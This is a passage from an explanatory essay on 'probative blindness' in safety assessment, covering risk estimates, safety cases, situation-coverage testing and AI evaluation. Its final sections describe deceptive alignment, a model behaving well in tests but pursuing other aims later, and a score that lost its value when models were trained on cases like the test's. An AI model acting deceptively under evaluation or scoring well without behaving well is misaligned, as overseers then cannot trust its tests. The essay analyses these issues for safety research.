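The chance of thirty safe years is 99.7% at the analysts' rate and 97.0% at the true rate. The ratio is about 1.03, so thirty safe years are barely better evidence for the estimate than a pass from review A was for the ride. With 100 identical rides, the figures would be 74% and 5%, and a clean record would be useful evidence. But many dangerous systems are one of a kind, or change too much over the years for anyone to pool their records.

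When an estimate cannot be checked against results, people have to trust the method that produced it. Rae, McDermid and Alexander argued in 2012 that this trust had no empirical support. In the manifesto, Rae and colleagues extend the criticism to safety research, where they find people's guesses about risk presented as actual risk, and the output of unvalidated models as objective measurement. Some researchers put expert opinions through formal procedures for ranking or reaching consensus. The manifesto likens this to measuring Chicago's temperature with a thermometer in Brisbane. A more precise thermometer would not help, nor would asking experts how to weight readings from several thermometers there. This fits Rae and Alexander's 2017 finding about combined expert estimates.

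The argument that bad risk assessments discredit only themselves works only if readers can tell good assessments from bad ones. *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (2014), by Rae, Alexander and McDermid, proposes a maturity model for quantitative risk assessment, a scale for grading how well developed a practice is. Such a scale can expose a careless assessment, but showing that assessments with high grades predict accidents better would take separate evidence.

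None of this proves that the numbers are wrong. An assessment may also help engineers choose between two similar designs, since the same errors could affect both estimates and largely cancel out. The argument that an assessment is probatively blind is strongest when an organisation presents a single figure as the risk, and a regulator or the public accepts the system because that figure is low.

### The dispute over safety cases

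Critics of safety cases argue that people who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to find that it is. The engineer Nancy Leveson has suggested that safety cases may do harm, apart from what they cost. In the podcast, Rae said supporters would reply that every safety activity implies a claim, because nobody identifies and controls hazards without believing that this makes the system safer. In their view, it is better to make the claim explicit so that a regulator can check it and look for gaps. This depends on the regulator having the time and knowledge to do so, and the people who signed off the Nimrod safety case did not look at it closely.

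Habli and colleagues concede to critics that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor. The main review of safety cases' effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews about people's own experience, and accounts of successful projects are "little more than detailed anecdotes". But they point out that most other safety activities have no better support. They therefore want to ask whether requiring safety cases is better than the alternatives and, if so, where, when and how.

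One alternative is for each industry to follow detailed, prescriptive standards. If those standards also rest on expert opinion, as Osborne and colleagues say of BS EN 61508, they have no obvious advantage. Habli and colleagues oppose testing safety cases against the assumption that they have no effect, because a safety case at least takes money from other safety activities. They propose to set out rival theories of how safety cases change what engineers do, including some "quite negative" ones, and to run studies that could distinguish between them. For example, observation might show that engineers come to understand their system through the manual effort of writing a safety case. Researchers often treat that effort as a weakness and try to automate it. If the effort does produce understanding, automation would deliver the same document without that benefit.

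Comparing the alternatives is sensible for a government that has to choose between them, but it does not tell a passenger how much confidence an approved safety case deserves, because the best available method may still be weak. The researchers also have an interest in the result. Rae said that the York group depends on the existence of safety cases, and that engineers asked why they write them might answer that York told them to. He found the opposing evidence no more convincing, because opponents tend to point to an accident at an organisation that had a safety case, which repeats the mistake of choosing examples by their outcome.

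### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to ask, as Rae suggested in 2014, whether a proposed activity would reveal a problem if there were one. Rae and Alexander intended their 2017 account of the features of probative blindness to be used in a similar way, to examine activities that organisations already carry out. Osborne and colleagues propose that a company map its practice before changing anything. None of these proposals comes with a trial showing that it reduces false assurance. This is normal for the field. According to the manifesto, systematic reviews consistently find many publications on any safety theory but very few evaluations of whether it works, and most of those are poor.

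A more radical option is to stop doing safety work that nobody can justify. Provan and Rae told the inspectors that some organisations wanted to do this, and that others wanted to spend the time on different activities, such as learning teams. Provan argued that managers should concentrate on how people do the work rather than on whether it matches the requirements. Field staff at one company had told him that they reported only what they couldn't hide, because they expected criticism. Provan's approach makes sense as a way to get better evidence, but it belongs to a movement, sometimes called the "New View" of safety, that is itself short of evidence. *The Emperor has no clothes* (2022), a position paper critical of the movement, found no peer-reviewed evidence on whether the movement's propositions are valid or reduce incidents.

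Trials that count accidents would need to be enormous, so the manifesto suggests testing an earlier step in the causal chain. If a manager's behaviour is supposed to make work safer by improving what workers know, researchers can measure the behaviour and the knowledge, even though they probably cannot measure the effect on safety. For probative blindness, the corresponding step is whether an activity reveals a danger that is known to be there.

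Software engineers already have a technique for this, called mutation testing. They make small deliberate errors in a program and count how many its tests detect. If the tests miss most of the errors, passing them is weak evidence that the program works. Alexander has worked on the technique for years, and in 2018 co-wrote an evaluation of it in a nuclear industry case study. A company could try something similar with its other safety activities, by removing the controls for a known hazard from a copy of a design and seeing whether the reviewers object. This would give an estimate of how often an unsafe system passes, which the fairground manager knew and real engineers don't. The estimate would cover only the kinds of fault that somebody had thought to plant, and reviewers who knew about the exercise might look harder than usual.

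## What does it mean for machine learning and autonomous systems?

The abstract of Rae and Alexander's 2017 article mentions neither machine learning nor autonomous systems, but they co-wrote a report on testing robots in 2015, and Alexander published an essay on generative AI in 2026. Both works discuss safety activities that may reveal very little, but neither uses the term "probative blindness", so most of the connection comes from applying the idea, not from arguments Rae and Alexander have made. Feakins and colleagues, who write about safety cases for advanced AI, cite the 2017 article, but only on the history of risk cases.

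### Generated hazard lists

*Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens* (Alexander, 2026) starts from the premise that nobody yet knows how generative AI will help or harm people. Alexander thinks anyone who claims certainty about this is foolish or dishonest. People still have to decide now whether to use it. It works well on some tasks and badly on others, and the boundary between them is very hard to understand.

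Alexander therefore argues that the amount of care should match the risk. Someone who uses AI to make a picture in place of clip art needs no formal process. An organisation that uses AI to decide who gets credit or housing, or to summarise medical investigations, should foresee likely failures, try to prevent or catch them, and monitor what happens. This may take as much effort as building custom software, and a use that looked fine in a prototype may prove unworkable.

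The passage closest to probative blindness is about safety engineers, who might use AI to model a system, analyse hazards, work out requirements, write safety cases or study accidents. Alexander argues that these activities are valuable because they discover things nobody knew before and give engineers insight into their system. They also produce hazard lists, safety cases and fault trees, which are diagrams that trace an accident back to the failures that could cause it. But "those artefacts are not the point", and the validity of some, such as the overall probability at the top of a fault tree, is "deeply questionable". Nobody can tell from the artefacts alone how well the engineers came to understand their system.

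Suppose the fairground engineers cancel their hazard meeting and paste a description of the ride into a chatbot, which returns eighty neatly worded hazards. One is "restraint opens during ride". The meeting might have produced the same line, but someone would probably have asked how the restraint could open, and a colleague might have remembered that rain gets into the latch. The generated list looks complete without anyone having to think about the latch, and when a supplier changes the latch next year, none of the engineers will know why that matters.

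A long and specific hazard list used to be some evidence of effort, because writing one without thinking about the ride was tedious. Once software can produce such a list in a minute, careful and careless teams can hand in similar ones. A manager who still treats length and polish as signs of a thorough analysis will get false assurance. Alexander does not make this point about effort, but it follows from the argument that the value lies in the process.

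The claim about results is a little too strong when the results are bad, because an expert who notices that a list omits an obvious hazard learns that something went wrong. The claim is much more convincing when the list looks good. Alexander offers it as an expert's judgement, without an experiment comparing teams that analysed the same system with and without AI. Such an experiment might find benefits. For example, engineers who held their meeting first and then compared their list with a generated one might find a hazard they had missed, though they would have to work out whether it applied to their ride. Alexander allows for this, saying that it may be possible to benefit from AI in safety analysis but that "we should approach it with great caution".

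Alexander is even more wary of letting generative AI control dangerous equipment directly, for example by adjusting a patient's treatment or turning spoken instructions into a car's movements. Safety would then depend on a technology with almost none of the guarantees engineers expect of safety-critical software. Before anyone tries this, Alexander wants laboratory research, standards agreed industry-wide, and specialised methods of safety analysis.

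### Tests that leave out the dangerous situation

*Situation coverage* (Alexander, Hawkins and Rae, 2015) begins with two invented accidents. In one, a delivery robot's software treats a large object on the roof of an ice-cream van as a weapon, and the robot swerves through a garden fence. In the other, a robot leaves the road to avoid a pile-up, calculating that it can skid to a halt on the grass. The grass is covered in snow, and the robot slides towards a crowd of children.

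Both robots could pass ordinary testing. Engineers can run every line of the software without testing it in snow, because there may be no line that deals with snow. Engineers who test every written requirement will miss the problem if nobody wrote a requirement about snow. A small set of typical journeys probably won't include snow either. The people who write the tests may also share the programmers' mistaken assumptions, which would make the tests weakest where the software is weakest.

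A robot that cannot cope with snow will pass a set of tests without snow as often as one that can. Passing therefore has no probative value for this fault, even after ten thousand more runs in dry weather.

Situation coverage measures how much of the outside world's variety a set of tests includes. Alexander and colleagues illustrate it with a simulated self-driving car.

1. The engineers decide which features of the world to vary. In the example, these are the road layout and the other road users.
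2. They reduce each feature to a manageable number of types. Nobody can test every possible road map, so they treat each junction as a place where roads may arrive from the north, south, east or west. Each road is either there or not, and there must be at least one, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 junction shapes. For road users they choose cars, bicycles, heavy lorries and pedestrians.
3. They combine the types. If the car has to meet each junction shape and each type of road user at least once, there are 15 + 4 = 19 boxes to tick. If it has to meet every type of road user at every shape, there are 15 × 4 = 60.
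4. They run simulations, and tick a box only when the car has actually had to react to, say, a bicycle at a crossroads. They could instead tick the box whenever the map contains both a bicycle and a crossroads, but the car might never meet the two together.
5. They generate more tests to fill the empty boxes, ideally with several different runs for each.

The number of boxes depends heavily on how much the engineers simplify. Alexander and colleagues say real use would need at least eight directions and possibly sixteen. By the same arithmetic, eight directions would give 255 junction shapes and 1,020 boxes, and sixteen would give more than 260,000 boxes.

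Even ticking the sixty boxes could lead engineers to a real fault. Suppose the car's software makes no allowance for the length of a lorry, so the car turns right just as a lorry turns left, and the back of the lorry swings into its path. The criterion requires a test with a lorry at that junction, so the engineers have some chance of seeing the fault. But the boxes do not specify who approaches from where, or how fast, so Alexander and colleagues admit that a tester could tick all sixty without running the dangerous case.

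Each box depends on what they call a uniformity hypothesis, the assumption that the car will behave alike, or at least fail alike, in all the situations in that box. If this is false, a tick gives assurance about situations that nobody has tested. They therefore want a theory to justify each choice of boxes, based for instance on what has caused trouble for similar systems. They also want experiments with planted faults to expose the weaknesses of a criterion. They warn against letting a computer generate tests only to satisfy the measure, because it may fill the boxes with a patchwork of easy runs. They say it is quite unclear how much confidence a figure below 100% deserves.

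Alexander and colleagues propose measuring situation coverage anyway, as one check among several. An engineer who calls a set of tests adequate is already claiming that it includes enough situations, and an explicit list lets other people see what is missing. The aviation software standard DO-178C requires a measure called MCDC, which concerns how thoroughly tests exercise the decisions inside a program. Alexander and colleagues call the explicit rationale for trusting that measure "extremely flimsy", but they think the requirement is justifiable because the industry does not rely on it alone.

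### Does situation coverage find more faults?

Alexander and colleagues expected experiments to confirm that situation coverage was a cost-effective way of finding faults, but the results have been disappointing. Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, planted faults in a simple simulated car and compared tests guided by situation coverage with randomly generated tests. The two methods performed similarly, with a very slight advantage for situation coverage. Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage*, made a similar comparison at a road intersection in varied environmental conditions and found no advantage for their version of situation coverage.

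Random tests may fill a short list of boxes by chance. If sixty boxes are equally likely to come up and each run ticks one, 200 random runs will fill about 58 of them, so a deliberate search can add little. But a box for a rare situation that comes up once in 10,000 runs has only a 2% chance of being ticked in those 200. These figures are arithmetic, not findings from either experiment. Alexander and colleagues gave a similar reason for searching deliberately in 2015. They added that engineers' estimates of what is rare will be at least slightly wrong, so some situations they expect almost never to happen will be more common than they think.

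The experiments also affect how much assurance anyone should take from a coverage figure. Neither experiment gives much reason to believe that a developer who reports that tests covered 98% of situations has found more of the faults than one who reports 5,000 random runs, even though the first report will sound more convincing.

Both methods depend on the simulator. *SASSI* (Lesage and Alexander, 2021), a paper on testing robots that work alongside people, points out that a safety case using simulation has to establish that the simulated environment represents the real one. If simulated snow grips the wheels like tarmac, testing on it gives no evidence about driving on real snow. Engineers must also choose which configurations to test from a practically infinite number. Researchers at York are still developing the approach. *SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025) describes an initial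 version, for a drone in a mine, that combines varied test cases with real-time monitoring and the detection of safety violations.

### A score that lost its probative value

Machine learning developers can also weaken a test by training a system on cases like the ones in it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) describes experiments at the AI company Anthropic on older versions of its language model, Claude. One test measured how often a model misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score, but not its results in separate audits.

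Rae and Alexander's article is nine years older than this experiment, so the following application of their idea is not theirs. If a model has not been trained on near-copies of the test, a good score has some probative value, because a model that behaves well in general is more likely to get one. With such training, a badly behaved model can also get a good score by learning the right responses to those cases and behaving as before everywhere else. On the fairground ride, the equivalent would be an owner who knows which seats will hold the sandbags and strengthens only those restraints. A pass could then be little better evidence of safety than one obtained by repeating the test until the ride passed.

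Kutasov and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a task that did not resemble the test. The model's own misbehaviour in the test's fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. That score is better evidence because the model had to carry something over from a different task. Training models on stories of AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped. Two models could therefore have equally good scores that deserve very different amounts of confidence, and nobody could tell which score to trust more without knowing how the developers had trained the models.

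The researchers ran the audits and found the discrepancy, so the experiment is not itself a case of probative blindness. It would be probative blindness if a developer trained a model on cases like those in the test, looked only at the score and concluded that the model was safe. The audits could lose their value in the same way if developers began to train on cases like those in the audits.

### Safety cases for AI

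A safety case could explain how much evidence such a score provides. Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and that the UK AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024. Two groups at York support safety cases but have criticised how people are applying them to AI.

In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) object that most work on the newest general-purpose models assesses a model's capabilities without considering where people will use it. The group, which includes John McDermid, a co-author of the first paper on probative blindness, wants safety cases to be balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case weighs safety against other values, such as fairness. An integrated one connects the technical evidence with social and ethical concerns, and a grounded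 one ties that evidence to specific hazards.

Their example of integration is software that recommends treatment for sepsis. One danger is that it recommends a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. The safety case should connect that danger with penalising the model for such recommendations during training. An overall accuracy figure would be weak evidence that the model avoids this mistake, since it can be right about most patients and still make it.

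Habli and colleagues also explain that human oversight may be less reassuring than it sounds, because staff may be unable to see how the AI reached a recommendation or may not feel safe disagreeing with it. The sentence "a doctor reviews every recommendation" in a safety case would not show whether doctors feel able to overrule the software.

Habli and colleagues still favour safety cases, since working through one can assure developers and operators that they have properly understood the risks. They think the method's greatest strength is that it encourages people to keep engaging with safety openly. They concede that without this attitude it can degenerate into paperwork, as it did with the Nimrod, and that there is still no conclusive evidence of its value.

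Feakins and colleagues think safety cases for advanced AI usually start too late. Many justify releasing a finished model on the grounds that it is safe "because the developer cannot find issues with the system". They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of the decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because it did not crash in tests. They want AI developers to base safety cases on a model's whole life, including what they removed from its training data and how they monitor it after release.

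Deceptive alignment, one of the two hazards in the paper's worked example, shows why tests before release may not be enough. A deceptively aligned model behaves as its developers want during testing but pursues different aims later. Both this model and a well-behaved one would pass an ordinary test of behaviour, so the developers could not tell from a pass which they had.

Much of the record of careful development is process evidence, which is better at showing effort than success. Aircraft engineers can draw firmer conclusions from a design decision because they can predict fairly well what a stronger wing will do. The Claude experiments suggest that AI developers are less able to predict the effects of their decisions, since training that improved a test score did not improve the audit results. Even if the record shows that developers filtered material about biological weapons out of the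 training data, they still need to test whether the model can help someone make such a weapon.

Feakins and colleagues say that developers cannot remove all weapons knowledge, because the training data is so large. Developers can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add further safeguards because that training is imperfect, and document the risk that remains. Someone responsible for that risk must then decide whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. This kind of safety case is useful partly because it forces developers to record what they have not solved.

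They find a more basic fault in one published template, which offers evidence for the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. In that argument, a developer would have to explain why a dangerous model would have produced different results.

Some AI safety researchers doubt that safety cases are the right tool. Ryan Greenblatt argued in 2025 that they have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they harm how people form beliefs, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risk, throughout development, and that Greenblatt's criticism fits what they call "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision. This is a good defence of safety cases that are done well, but a regulator who has only the finished document may not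 be able to tell whether it is one of them. The regulator would do better to ask the developers what they changed because of the safety case.
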